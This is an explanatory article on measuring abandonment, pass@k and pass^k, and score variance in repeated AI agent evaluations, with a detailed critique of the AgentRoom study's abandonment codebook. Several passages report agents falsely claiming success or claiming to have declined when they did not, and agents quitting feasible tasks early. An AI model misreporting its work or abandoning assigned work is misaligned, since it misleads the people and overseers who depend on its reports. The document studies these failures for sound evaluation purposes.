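# Measuring abandonment and run-to-run variance in repeated AI agent evaluations

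## What does a repeated agent evaluation measure?

An AI agent is a language model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools such as a terminal or file editor and decides when the model continues. Researchers evaluate agents by giving them tasks, such as fixing a software bug, and checking the results. Most run each task once. But the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random, and one different command early on changes what the agent reads afterwards. A repeated evaluation runs the same task several times under identical settings and keeps every outcome.

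A two-point gain measured with one run per task may be due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on the same 500 software tasks, and each agent's best and worst scores on the full set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when random sampling was turned off.

### Five runs at one task

Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to build a small web service with user accounts and a login page, and gives it ten minutes. This limit is the budget, which could also be set in steps, tokens or money. Each complete attempt, started from a fresh copy of the environment, is a run. After each run, a scorer assesses what the agent left behind and produces a result. In this example, the result is a pass or fail from hidden tests and a quality score between 0 and 1. The numbers below are invented.

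| Run | How it ended | Minutes | Quality | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent finished the work | 6 | 0.85 | pass |
| 2 | Agent wrote one file and stopped | 1 | 0.10 | fail |
| 3 | Agent finished the work | 8 | 0.80 | pass |
| 4 | Agent finished the work | 7 | 0.75 | pass |
| 5 | Time ran out | 10 | 0.40 | fail |

Run 2 counts as abandonment because the agent chose to stop working on a feasible task while it still had budget and had not attempted required work. In run 5, by contrast, the agent worked until it ran out of time.

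To test whether two agents would do better together, the researcher next gives a pair of them the same task five times. The lone agent and the pair are the two arms of her experiment. If she then repeats the comparison with a second model and a second task, she should compare the arms separately within each combination of model and task, called a stratum. Otherwise, an arm that happens to get more runs on the easier task will look better for that reason alone.

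These terms vary between groups. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial", a scorer a "grader" and a scaffold an "agent harness". It also points out that an agent evaluation tests the scaffold and the model together. A score reported for Sonnet 4.6 is therefore a score for Sonnet 4.6 in a particular scaffold.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

For pass-or-fail results, three measures dominate. pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") the chance that all k succeed. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the usual estimator for pass@k. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k. With c successes in m runs of one task, pass@1 is simply c/m, and the other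 two are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and equals zero when b is larger than a.

The five runs above have c = 3 and m = 5. Take k = 2. Five runs make ten possible pairs. Only one pair (runs 2 and 5) contains no success, and three pairs (1 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 4) contain nothing but successes. So:

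- pass@1 = 3/5 = 0.6
- pass@2 = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9
- pass^2 = 3/10 = 0.3

The remaining six pairs hold one pass and one fail, and they make up the whole gap between 0.9 and 0.3.

Treating 0.6 as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 gives a biased estimate, as Chen and colleagues show. This calculation draws two runs with replacement, so run 2 can be paired with itself and counted as two failures. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the proper estimator as an average over subsets drawn without replacement, which the shortcut approaches only when the number of runs is large. For pass^2, the same mistake gives an overestimate of 0.36, compared with 0.30 from the proper estimator.

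Unbiased does not mean precise. Had run 5 scraped through, c would be 4, and pass^2 would have doubled from 0.3 to 0.6.

The formulas also assume that runs are independent and have the same chance of success. Each run therefore needs a fresh environment, because an agent that finds files from an earlier attempt is doing a different task. A more basic error is to count unit tests as runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the example of an agent that makes one submission and passes 4 of its 10 unit tests. Counting those tests as runs gives a pass@5 of 0.976. With 2 of 5 tests passed, the same error gives a pass@5 of 1, although the share of passing tests is the same. Pass@5 can't be calculated from a single submission, because it is only one run.

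With many tasks, the evaluator computes each measure for each task and then averages across tasks. Averaging first can give a very different result. In the retail half of τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single run and roughly 25% of the time on all of eight runs. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the agent would have succeeded on all eight runs about 2% of the time (0.61 to the eighth power). The actual figure is more than ten times that, so the tasks must have differed greatly, with the agent nearly always succeeding on some and rarely on others.

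Which measure to prefer depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k measures the result of picking the best of k attempts with advance knowledge of the tests. That suits a programmer with a good test suite. It is less useful for an airline customer, who gets only one attempt and cannot have the agent try again if it cancels the wrong flight. Pass@k and pass^k can differ widely. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, a coding model, in a scaffold called R2E-Gym and measured a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

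### What one average hides

None of these measures distinguishes run 2 from run 5, because both count as fails. The average quality score can also be the same for agents that behave quite differently. It is 0.58 for the five runs, and it would also be 0.58 for a second agent that scored 0.55, 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.61.

A repeated agent evaluation measures three things: how good the work is when the agent finishes it, how often the agent stops early, and how much its scores vary between runs, usually given as a standard deviation. The first agent averages 0.80 over runs 1, 3 and 4, stops early in one of five runs, and has a standard deviation of 0.32. If the second agent finished every run, it averages 0.58, never stops early, and has a standard deviation of 0.03. A developer would want to know which kind of agent she has, because getting an agent to keep working may fix the first agent's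 problem but will do little for the second.

Real evaluations have the same problem. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute examined 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises and found one agent that had refused the task in 10% of its attempts. In a table of pass rates, those refusals look the same as failures caused by a lack of skill.

Another reason to report spread separately is that an agent can consistently perform badly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that pass. An agent that passes three of five runs scores 0.04, close to the minimum of 0. An agent that passes all five scores 1, as does an agent that fails all five.

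### The AgentRoom experiment

*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) addresses all three questions in one experiment and reports enough counts for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic. In the Solo arm, one coding agent works alone. In the AgentRoom arm, two agents running the same model start within a second of each other and work in the same folder. Software merges their simultaneous edits, and a few tools let each agent claim a file, post a message and look up who has claimed which file.

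Both arms get the same wall-clock time but not the same amount of computation. On task T4 with Sonnet 4.6, a lone agent used about 550 seconds of agent time and a pair used about 1,072. A difference between Solo and AgentRoom could therefore come from the coordination tools or just from the presence of a second agent. Cho and Lee ran further arms on T4 to separate these explanations, including one in which two agents work in separate folders and a script combines their files afterwards. However, the pooled analysis of abandonment compares only Solo with AgentRoom.

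It covers four tasks, all of them back-end services (the server side of a web application) in the TypeScript language:

| Task | What the agent must build | Files | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Login and authentication system | 6 | 300 s |
| T2 | Marketplace with orders and reviews | at least 10 | 300 s |
| T4 | Financial ledger with audit trail and fraud detection | at least 15 | 600 s |
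| T5 | Algorithmic trading platform | at least 15 | 900 s |

The pool excludes a fifth task, T3. The models are Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, both run in its Claude Code program, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, run in Codex. Three models on four tasks make 12 strata. Cho and Lee also tried Gemini 3 Flash, with only five runs per arm on T4, and GPT-5.4-mini, whose program kept crashing, but the pool excludes both. The companies host these models and can change them without notice. Cho and Lee argue that any such change would affect both arms alike, which is fair as long as the two arms ran over the same days.

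Before analysis, Cho and Lee dropped every run shorter than 30 seconds to remove login and network failures. On T4 they kept runs of 30 to 700 seconds, which allows some overrun of the 600-second budget. The lower limit would also exclude an agent that gave up after 20 seconds, which is plausible because the lone Gemini agents that abandoned T4 did so after 30 to 50 seconds. It also misses some crashes. In another T4 arm, seven runs crashed at about 32 seconds without producing any code, and Cho and Lee had to exclude them from the quality comparison separately.

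A cell is one arm in one stratum, and the number of runs varies considerably between cells. The counts for T4 are below. The quality comparison has fewer runs in some cells, partly because some runs have no score from the main scorer.

| Model, on T4 | Solo, abandonment count | AgentRoom, abandonment count | Solo, quality comparison | AgentRoom, quality comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 17 | 32 | 14 |
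| Haiku 4.5 | 35 | 17 | 35 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 21 | 12 | 17 |

The 12 strata contain 131 Solo runs and 94 AgentRoom runs. The nine strata outside T4 have only 46 Solo and 39 AgentRoom runs, or about five and four per stratum. Most of what the experiment can show about abandonment therefore comes from one task, the ledger.

Three scorers rate the code from 0 to 1. The first is an LLM judge, a language model (here Sonnet 4.6 itself) that reads the task and the code and marks coverage of the specification (35%), signs of correctness (30%), code quality (20%) and rigour of the tests (15%). The second, the regex scorer, searches the code for text patterns such as error handling and typed parameters, and adds in the share of tests that pass. The third counts similar features in the syntax tree, the structure that the TypeScript compiler builds when it parses a program. Cho and Lee use the judge's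 score for quality on T4 and the syntax-tree score for most comparisons across models. They use the regex score to select which runs to check for abandonment under their codebook, the written rule for labelling outcomes.

The judge and the regex scorer agree only loosely. Their scores correlate at 0.67 over 246 runs of T4, so each accounts for about 45% of the variance in the other. The judge also receives at most 4 KB of any file and 30 KB in total. Eight long files reach the total limit, and the ledger task requires at least fifteen files.

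The agents write most of their own tests, and none of the three scorers checks the finished service against independent tests. Cho and Lee later ran each saved program from T4, the ledger task, and tried ten basic functions. On average, 5.06 of the ten worked in AgentRoom's programs and 3.67 in Solo's. The judge ranked the two arms in the same order, but even AgentRoom's programs performed only about half of the functions tested.

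Cho and Lee's first headline claim is that a lone agent abandons tasks more often than a pair in an AgentRoom, with pooled odds of abandonment 13.7 times as high. Their second is that AgentRoom reduces the run-to-run standard deviation of quality scores by roughly 30 to 45% among runs that stayed within budget and did not fail.

Both claims concern models that already have successors. Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4.6 in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), and Sonnet 5.5 followed in September, according to its *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO* reports that Haiku 5.5 replaced Haiku 4.5 on 7 October. OpenAI was due to remove even GPT-5.5, a later model than the one in the study, from Codex for subscribers on 14 October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire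 GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 among that month's releases. The study's abandonment rates are therefore not estimates of how often current agents quit.

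## How can abandonment be told apart from other ways of failing?

A run that leaves one unfinished file behind may have crashed, run out of time or ended because the agent quit. The folder looks the same in all three cases. A run on a feasible task counts as abandonment if it meets three conditions:

- The agent itself ended the run.
- The agent still had usable budget.
- There was required work that the agent had neither done nor attempted.

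What ends a run depends partly on the scaffold. An agent usually stops by calling a "finish" tool, but many scaffolds also end the run when the model writes a message without calling a tool, which models sometimes do by accident. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents ask users about their lasting preferences. When an agent wrote plain text to the simulated user instead of using the messaging tool, the scaffold reminded it up to three times, and the reminders fixed at least 99% of these slips. A scaffold without reminders might have ended the run at the first slip, and the agent would have appeared to quit early. The log should therefore record whether the agent called the finish tool or failed to call any tool.

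The remaining budget has to be usable, because an agent that has filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, can't use the time it has left. An evaluator also needs to set a minimum that must remain, such as 10% of every budget, since an agent with fifteen seconds left may sensibly wrap up. The exact figure hardly matters in clear cases, such as the Gemini agents working alone on AgentRoom's ledger task that gave up after 30 to 50 seconds, when they had used only 5 to 8% of their ten minutes.

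To judge whether an agent attempted the required work, the evaluator needs a list of the required parts, written before the runs. A part counts as attempted if the agent took at least one real step towards it. An empty function with a "to do" comment doesn't count. Forgotten parts are harder to handle. An agent that builds five parts of a six-part service and forgets the last one meets all three conditions for abandonment, though few people would say it gave up. The simplest fix is to allow one missed part in tasks that have at least five. The evaluator can then relabel the runs without that allowance to see how much the abandonment rate changes.

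The three conditions depend on what the agent did and when, not on its motive, because readers of transcripts can't reliably tell whether an agent forgot the work or decided against it. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), human annotators labelled problems in real coding sessions and chose the same cause only 65% of the time.

### Failures that resemble abandonment

Several published lists of agent failures include "premature termination", but the category is usually too broad to identify abandonment. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, is a common starting point. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that its dataset holds more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, sorted into 14 kinds of failure. One of these is premature termination, which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes as an agent stopping before the task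 is complete. That description doesn't specify whether the agent had time left.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives a formal rule, which a run violates if its last output does not meet the task's end requirements. An agent that gives up violates this rule, but so does one that works until it runs out of time or one that makes a full attempt and gets the answer wrong. *Sentry* (2026) has a category called "termination miscalibration", which covers both agents that stop too early and agents that carry on after the work is done. These are opposite problems, and a fix for one could easily make the other worse.

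Refusal is the failure most similar to abandonment, because it can meet all three conditions: the agent ends the run, has nearly all its budget left and has done nothing. But an agent that refuses gives a reason why it should not do the task, for example that the task is harmful or against its rules. An agent that writes "this is too large to build here" and stops has abandoned the task. The distinction matters because refusals call for a change to the prompt or the model's safety training, not for a scaffold that tells the agent to keep going. If an agent stops to ask a question and nobody is there to answer, the run ends and belongs with the refusals, because the agent has given a reason for not starting.

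Stopping can also be the right thing to do. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is feasible, and the other differs in a single detail that makes going ahead a mistake, such as a missing parameter, a broken tool or two contradictory records. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the feasible task and explicitly declines, or asks for clarification, on the other. An agent that always quits or never quits therefore scores zero. The 17 models scored from 33.0% (GPT-4o) to 59.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

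A low abandonment rate is good only if the agent can still stop when it should, and an agent that does well on feasible tasks can do poorly on tasks that call for stopping. Gemini 3 Flash passed 91.7% of the feasible tasks but only 43.6% of those where it should have stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. An evaluator who used only feasible tasks would prefer Gemini 3 Flash and would not find out that it continues when it should stop.

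The test does not give an abandonment rate, because an agent could fail a feasible task either by refusing it or by making a real attempt and leaving out one required action. Each model also ran each task only once, so the results can't show whether an agent that quit would quit again.

Honest failure after full effort is easier to tell apart from abandonment. The agent attempts every part of the task, some of the result doesn't work, and the agent stops. This doesn't meet the third condition, because the agent left no required work unattempted. It is a failure of skill, and more persistence may not help.

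It is best to record false claims of completion and loops in their own columns, next to the label for how the run ended, because neither is itself a way for a run to end. One agent can write a single file, announce that the service is complete and stop, while another can attempt all six parts, break the login page and make the same announcement. Only the first run is abandonment, although both end with the same false claim. An agent that repeats a failing command usually does so until it runs out of steps, so the run ends in budget exhaustion.

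Finally, the evaluator may cut a run short to save money. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) automated this by training simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to predict, from the first round of interaction, whether a run would eventually fail. A program checked each run at each of its first six rounds and stopped those that looked hopeless. The method has a target for recall, here the share of eventually successful runs that survive every check. With a 90% target, it saved up to 60.2% of the generated tokens (word fragments) in a crafting game. With a 95% target, the saving in the same setting fell to 45.0%.

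The models were small (1.7 to 7 billion parameters), so the savings may not carry over to larger agents. But any early stopping of this kind makes abandonment harder to measure. A 90% target means losing about one in ten runs that would have succeeded. The program also stops some runs that the agent would have abandoned a few rounds later, and nobody can know which. Counting every stopped run as "not abandoned" therefore makes the abandonment rate too low. Methods for time-to-event data can handle stopped runs, but turning early stopping off is simpler in a study of abandonment.

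### The evidence

Six kinds of evidence help to separate these cases, and each can mislead if used alone.

| Evidence | What it helps to decide | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exit reason in the scaffold's log | Whether the agent, a limit, a fault or the evaluator ended the run | A "normal" exit covers both finished and abandoned work |
| Share of each budget used | Whether the agent could have continued | Time may remain when the context window is full |
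| Last few actions | Whether the agent was working, looping or reacting to an error | The last error may have been easy to get past |
| Final message | Whether the agent refused, asked a question or claimed success | The claim may be false |
| Files or other state changed | How much work exists | A crash and an abandonment can leave identical files |
| Requirements never touched | Whether the agent attempted the work | An overlooked part looks like a rejected one |

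The exit reason is the best place to start because a program records it, so no one has to interpret it. For example, *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, identifies timeouts, step limits and overfull context windows mainly from signals that the software emits during the run, and uses the transcript to identify errors in the agent's decisions.

The log helps, though, only if its categories separate abandonment from other kinds of failure. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a test session ended normally if the agent called the finish tool and abnormally if it ended any other way. Abnormal endings included hitting the step limit, which is budget exhaustion, being stopped by the evaluator's software for making no progress, and returning an empty response, which might be a fault in the model service. Wu and colleagues report these together, and they add up to 254 of 9,088 test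 sessions, or 2.8%, across the four versions of the experiment. A session in which the agent quit halfway by calling the finish tool would count as a normal ending.

*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that 75% of failures triggered no system error. The systems instead returned plausible but unusable answers. An exit code can therefore rule out a crash, but it can't identify abandonment.

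Asking the agent whether it failed, or reading its final message, works badly. One tester ran a browser agent 160 times, with twenty runs for each combination of two models and four tasks, and compared the final state of the page with a success condition that the agent never saw. The agent claimed success in 91 runs that had failed. It did not report a failure in any of the 160 runs, so a label based on its own reports would have found none. The test was small, and nobody else has repeated it. In separate runs where the tester deliberately broke the login session halfway through, one of the models did report the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

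Agents can also claim to have held back when they did not. Liu and colleagues found this in 115 (2.6%) of the runs on tasks where the agent should have stopped. In 17.8% of the runs on those tasks, the agent took no harmful action but also gave no refusal, so a user could not tell whether it had noticed the problem or just stalled. The final message is good evidence of a refusal or a question, because those consist of words, but the evaluator has to look at the files to see whether the work got done.

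### An ordered decision rule

One run can fit several descriptions, so the order of the questions matters. The rule below stops at the first "yes". If a question can't be answered from the records, the run is undetermined and the later questions don't apply.

1. Did a fault in the scaffold, network, model service or environment end the run, or leave the agent no way to continue? Infrastructure failure.
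2. Did a person or a monitoring program stop the run before its budget ran out? Evaluator cutoff.
3. Did the run reach its limit on time, steps, tokens or money? Budget exhaustion.
4. Was the task impossible as given? Stop on an impossible task.
5. Did the agent decline the task, or ask a question instead of doing it? Refusal or question.
6. Had the agent attempted all of the required parts, or all but one if there are at least five? Finished attempt, whether it passed or failed.
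7. Did the agent still have at least 10% of every budget? Abandonment.
8. Anything else is undetermined.

The first question is about infrastructure because a crash can look like almost any other ending. The first three questions leave only runs that the agent itself ended. The next two exclude runs where the agent had a good reason to stop, and the last two check for unattempted work and unused budget. If a run reaches the end of the list, the agent stopped very close to its limit with required work untouched. It may have given up or been pacing itself.

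To answer the fourth question, the evaluator needs proof that the task can be done, ideally a successful run in the same environment. A reference solution also works if someone has tested it there.

Here is the rule applied to six invented runs. The task is again to build a small web service within ten minutes, and it has six required parts: a database, sign-up, a login page, logout, password reset and tests.

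| Run | What the records show | Decided by question | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model service fails after 40 seconds and never recovers. One file exists. | 1 | Infrastructure failure |
| B | After one minute the agent writes "The service is complete" and calls the finish tool. One file exists, and five parts are untouched. | 7 | Abandonment, with a false claim |
| C | The agent tries all six parts, reports that login still fails and stops after seven minutes. | 6 | Finished attempt, failed |
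| D | The agent repeats a mistyped install command until the ten minutes are up. | 3 | Budget exhaustion, with a loop |
| E | After 20 seconds the agent writes that it will not build anything that stores passwords. | 5 | Refusal |
| F | The log breaks off after three minutes with no exit reason. Two files exist. | 1 | Undetermined |

Runs A and B leave the same folder contents and differ only in their logs. Run F leaves two files after three minutes, which could equally mean that the agent quit or that the scaffold crashed. Assuming that the agent quit could count a software fault as abandonment.

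The undetermined runs should stay in the table of results. If 20 runs include 4 abandonments and 2 undetermined runs, the abandonment rate is between 20% and 30%, depending on what happened in those two. If one arm has many more undetermined runs than the other, its logging needs fixing before anyone compares the arms. A codebook that sorts every low-scoring run into either abandonment or infrastructure failure, as AgentRoom's does, has no label for runs such as C, E or F.

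The first question is whether a fault ended the run or made it impossible to continue. An error in the log is not enough to answer yes, because logs of successful runs often contain many errors. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents cope with flawed instructions, gives an example. An agent had to use online services to complete a two-part request, and the first service replied that it had found no results. In one run, the agent moved on to the second part and succeeded. In another, where it could also ask the user for clarification, it instead immediately chose an action named "give_up_and_restart".

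The second run counts as abandonment under the ordered rule. The first run got past the same empty reply, so the task was feasible, and in the second run the agent quit at once without trying the second part. A rule that counted every empty reply from a service as an infrastructure failure would miss this. The tolerance for one missed part doesn't apply, because the request had only two parts and the agent skipped half the work.

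Bao and colleagues suggest that the option to ask for clarification itself encourages agents to give up. That may be right, but it rests on one pair of runs, and two runs of the same agent can differ by chance. In their wider results on tasks with online services, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 51.0% on requests with an unclear purpose when it could not ask questions, and 1.8% when it could. Bao and colleagues mention overloaded context, badly formatted commands and giving up as possible causes. The scores alone can't show how much each contributed to the drop. Counting how the runs ended would help separate the causes, which matters because their remedies have little in common.

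### Agreement between readers

A program can answer most questions about faults, cutoffs and budgets from the logs, but someone has to read the transcript to decide whether an agent refused or made a real attempt at password reset. Two readers may disagree, so the evaluator should measure how often they do.

The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two readers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

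$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of runs on which the readers agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each reader assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as in their actual labels. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Published agreement on failure labels is mostly decent. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that a language model and human experts reached 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77 for MAST. For a human and a language model naming failures, *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports 0.72 on examples from research papers and 0.81 on examples from the code-sharing site GitHub. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people chose each failed run's main category from four derived from MAST, and reached 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two readers. This figure is less reassuring because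 the three had software backgrounds and had practised together beforehand. A fourth person then reviewed the labels, and in 21% of runs the final set differed from everything the three had proposed.

Each of these values covers a whole set of labels, so agreement on premature termination alone could be higher or lower. Percentage agreement is especially misleading for a rare label. Suppose two readers each review the same 100 runs and find 7 abandonments, but only 4 of those runs are the same. They disagree on 6 runs and agree on 94. By chance they would agree on 0.07² + 0.93², or about 87%, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54. They agreed on only four of the ten runs that at least one of them called abandonment.

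Kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if readers agree on nearly every case, so *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports plain percentages instead. It is best to print the counts: how many runs both readers called abandonment, how many only the first did, how many only the second did, and how many neither did. Anyone can compute either measure from those.

Language models now do much of the transcript reading, since few teams can afford to have people read thousands of them. *CooperBench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can work together, used a model that had to support each label with short extracts from the transcript. Human experts then labelled 50 runs independently and agreed with the model on 48. With so small a sample, that result is consistent with a true agreement rate anywhere from 86 to 99%. Requiring extracts is worth copying, because a person can check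 a quoted refusal in seconds.

A reader who knows that a run failed will tend to find something wrong with it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) labelled errors in 500 debates between agents that had ended in a correct answer, using the transcript alone and without revealing the outcome. Hiding the score would also suit abandonment labels, since none of the seven questions in the rule requires knowing the score.

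## When is an abandonment label independent of the scorer?

An abandonment label is independent of the scorer if an evaluator could produce it without running the scorer. Suppose she reports that pairs of agents abandon fewer tasks and also do better work. If she derives the label partly from the quality score, the same evidence supports both claims, and the claim about abandonment may add little.

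Label and score will still go together, because an agent that stops after one file leaves little to score. Independence concerns only how the evaluator makes the label. It requires four things:

1. The label uses no score as an input.
2. The label shares no ingredients with the score. If the scorer gives points for having several files, a label based on the number of files is not independent of it.
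3. The evaluator fixes the label before seeing results. Otherwise she may pick, without meaning to, the cutoff that gives the clearest difference.
4. The label means the same in every arm. If agents in two arms behave alike, the label should be equally easy to earn in both.

Some abandonments are clear from the log. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tests agents on 100 research tasks, describes a run by Qwen3.7-Max that ended after four turns and about 65 seconds. The log shows that the model ended its own turn. It had sketched a hypothesis, written no experiment code, and announced that it was stopping and ready for its next instruction. The run earned a reward of 0, but the reward isn't needed to label it an abandonment.

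### How a quality difference becomes an abandonment difference

In a hypothetical example, lone agents and pairs each stop early in 20 of 100 runs. Every lone agent that stops early leaves a folder that scores below 0.3. A pair that stops early leaves the beginnings of two agents' work, which is enough to raise the folder's score above 0.3 in half of these runs.

If the evaluator looks for abandonment only among runs that score below 0.3, she finds 20 abandonments among the lone agents and 10 among the pairs. The odds of abandonment then appear to be 2.25 times as high for lone agents (20/80 divided by 10/90). Agents in both arms stopped equally often, so the whole difference comes from the score.

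Using the score in the label can also count runs that weren't abandoned. For example, the label "low score and few files" would include a run where the agent worked until the end and attempted everything in one badly written file. Any change that improves the code will then reduce the apparent abandonment rate, even if agents stop at the same point as before.

### The AgentRoom codebook

Cho and Lee wrote their codebook as a script that reads each run's duration, regex score and number of source files left. The script labels only runs with a regex score below 0.3. It labels such a run abandonment if the run lasted under 200 seconds or left at most two source files, and infrastructure failure otherwise.

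The rule is short enough to criticise, and anyone with the three numbers can apply it and get the same labels. Cho and Lee committed the script to their repository before they ran the pooled analysis, so they did not adjust the rule to improve that result. They also published results for the ledger task, T4, under twelve combinations of cutoffs: four for duration (150, 200, 250 and 300 seconds) and three for files (one, two and three). The pooled odds ratio, which is the odds of abandonment in Solo divided by the odds in AgentRoom, never fell below 6.3.

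The twelve combinations produce only three different results, because changing the duration cutoff made no difference to any count:

| Most source files allowed | Sonnet 4.6, Solo and AgentRoom | Haiku 4.5, Solo and AgentRoom | GPT-5.4, Solo and AgentRoom | Pooled odds ratio on T4 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/33 and 0/17 | 12/35 and 1/17 | 9/17 and 0/21 | 24.2 (3.5 to 169) |
| 2 (the published rule) | 6/33 and 0/17 | 12/35 and 1/17 | 9/17 and 2/21 | 11.9 (3.0 to 47) |
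| 3 | 6/33 and 0/17 | 12/35 and 1/17 | 10/17 and 6/21 | 6.3 (2.1 to 19) |

Cho and Lee explain that duration made no difference because every run the script labelled abandonment had either ended within 150 seconds or used its full budget. Under the ordered rule for run endings, the runs that used their full budget count as budget exhaustion.

The duration cutoff already includes every low-scoring run that ended early, so the file cutoff adds only runs that used up their time to those labeled as abandonment. For example, the two GPT-5.4 pairs in the middle row appear only when the file cutoff rises from one file to two, and no duration cutoff up to 300 seconds includes them.

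The sweep doesn't show how many of the 27 Solo abandonments on T4 also used their full time, because none of its twelve settings uses duration alone. Many probably ended early, since Cho and Lee describe the typical case as a single stub written in the first 80 seconds or so. A duration-only setting would have been more informative than most of the twelve.

### The score inside the label

On their project page, Cho and Lee call abandonment "scorer-independent" and, in the same sentence, define it as a "sub-threshold run". The label doesn't depend on the LLM judge, so the judge's preferences can't affect it, but it does depend on the regex scorer. Cho and Lee state that the pooled finding also holds under their other scorers, but the sweep uses only the regex score and keeps the threshold at 0.3.

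That threshold could easily miss an agent that quit. Every task starts from a template with a stub server file and one basic test. The share of tests that pass contributes up to 0.15 to the regex score, so an agent that leaves the template's test passing and writes no others gets half of the 0.3 threshold. A tidy stub with typed parameters and some error handling might add the other half, and the script would skip the run even if the agent stopped after a minute. Trying thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4, and no threshold at all, would show how much this matters.

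The label and the regex score also both depend on the number of files. The label requires at most two, while the score's design category rewards having at least three. This direct overlap is small because file separation is one of five features in a category worth 15% of the score. The indirect overlap is probably larger. The scorer also rewards test cases, type definitions and a variety of error codes, which all become more common as agents write more code, and two agents usually write more code than one.

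The project has had this problem before. Cho and Lee first believed that pairs scored 3.82 times as high as lone agents. They later withdrew the figure and published three causes for it: a scorer that rewarded the number of files and lines, one bad baseline run, and a bug that stopped the agents from sharing their edits. The error shows how easily a measure based on file counts can favour two agents over one.

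### One rule, two arms

File counts favour pairs because agents in AgentRoom are prompted to claim the files they plan to create, and to choose a different file if their partner already has that one. A pair that spends ten minutes on three poor files avoids the abandonment label that a lone agent would get for one poor file in the same time, even though each member of the pair may have done no more than the lone agent.

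The effect is largest for GPT-5.4, which Cho and Lee describe as strongly inclined to put everything in a single file. The number of GPT-5.4 pairs labelled as abandoning is 0 of 21 with a cutoff of one file, 2 with a cutoff of two, and 6 with a cutoff of three, while the Solo count barely changes. Cho and Lee had dropped an earlier filter on file counts because it was biased against compact programs by GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but they kept a file count in the codebook.

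A rough correction allows a pair one more file than a lone agent. Recalculating from the published counts with cutoffs of two files for Solo and three for AgentRoom gives a pooled odds ratio of about 5.4 on T4. That is less than half the published 11.9 and below the range of the sweep, but still a large difference. This correction is also inconclusive, because the extra runs had run out of time and belong in neither count.

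Duration has a similar problem. If one agent in a pair quits after a minute and the other works for ten, the run lasts ten minutes and probably leaves plenty of files. A pair can therefore count as abandoning early only if both agents stop. At the Solo rates, lone agents running the same models would have abandoned about 20 of the 55 runs that AgentRoom pairs made on T4. If each agent in a pair quit as often as a lone agent running the same model, and independently of its partner, both would have quit in about 8 runs. The actual count was 3. Most of the drop from 20 to 3 could therefore come from having a spare agent, with no change in how often an agent quits. Partners face the same task, however, and may quit together more often than independence implies, which would raise the expected number above 8.

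The label's meaning also varies between tasks. The 200-second cutoff is a third of the budget on T4 but two-thirds on T1 and T2, which allow only 300 seconds. A low-scoring agent that stops at 190 seconds on T1 has used most of its time, yet the script treats it like one that stops at 190 seconds on the 15-minute trading task. A cutoff set as a share of each task's budget would avoid this problem. The sweep covers only T4, so it can't show that the full result from all four tasks is as stable as the T4 result, as Cho and Lee infer.

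### Infrastructure failures without a fault

The script's other label, infrastructure failure, is just as doubtful. It applies to any run that scored low, lasted at least 200 seconds and left three or more files. None of these criteria involves an infrastructure fault, and an agent that worked for ten minutes and wrote five bad files would meet all three.

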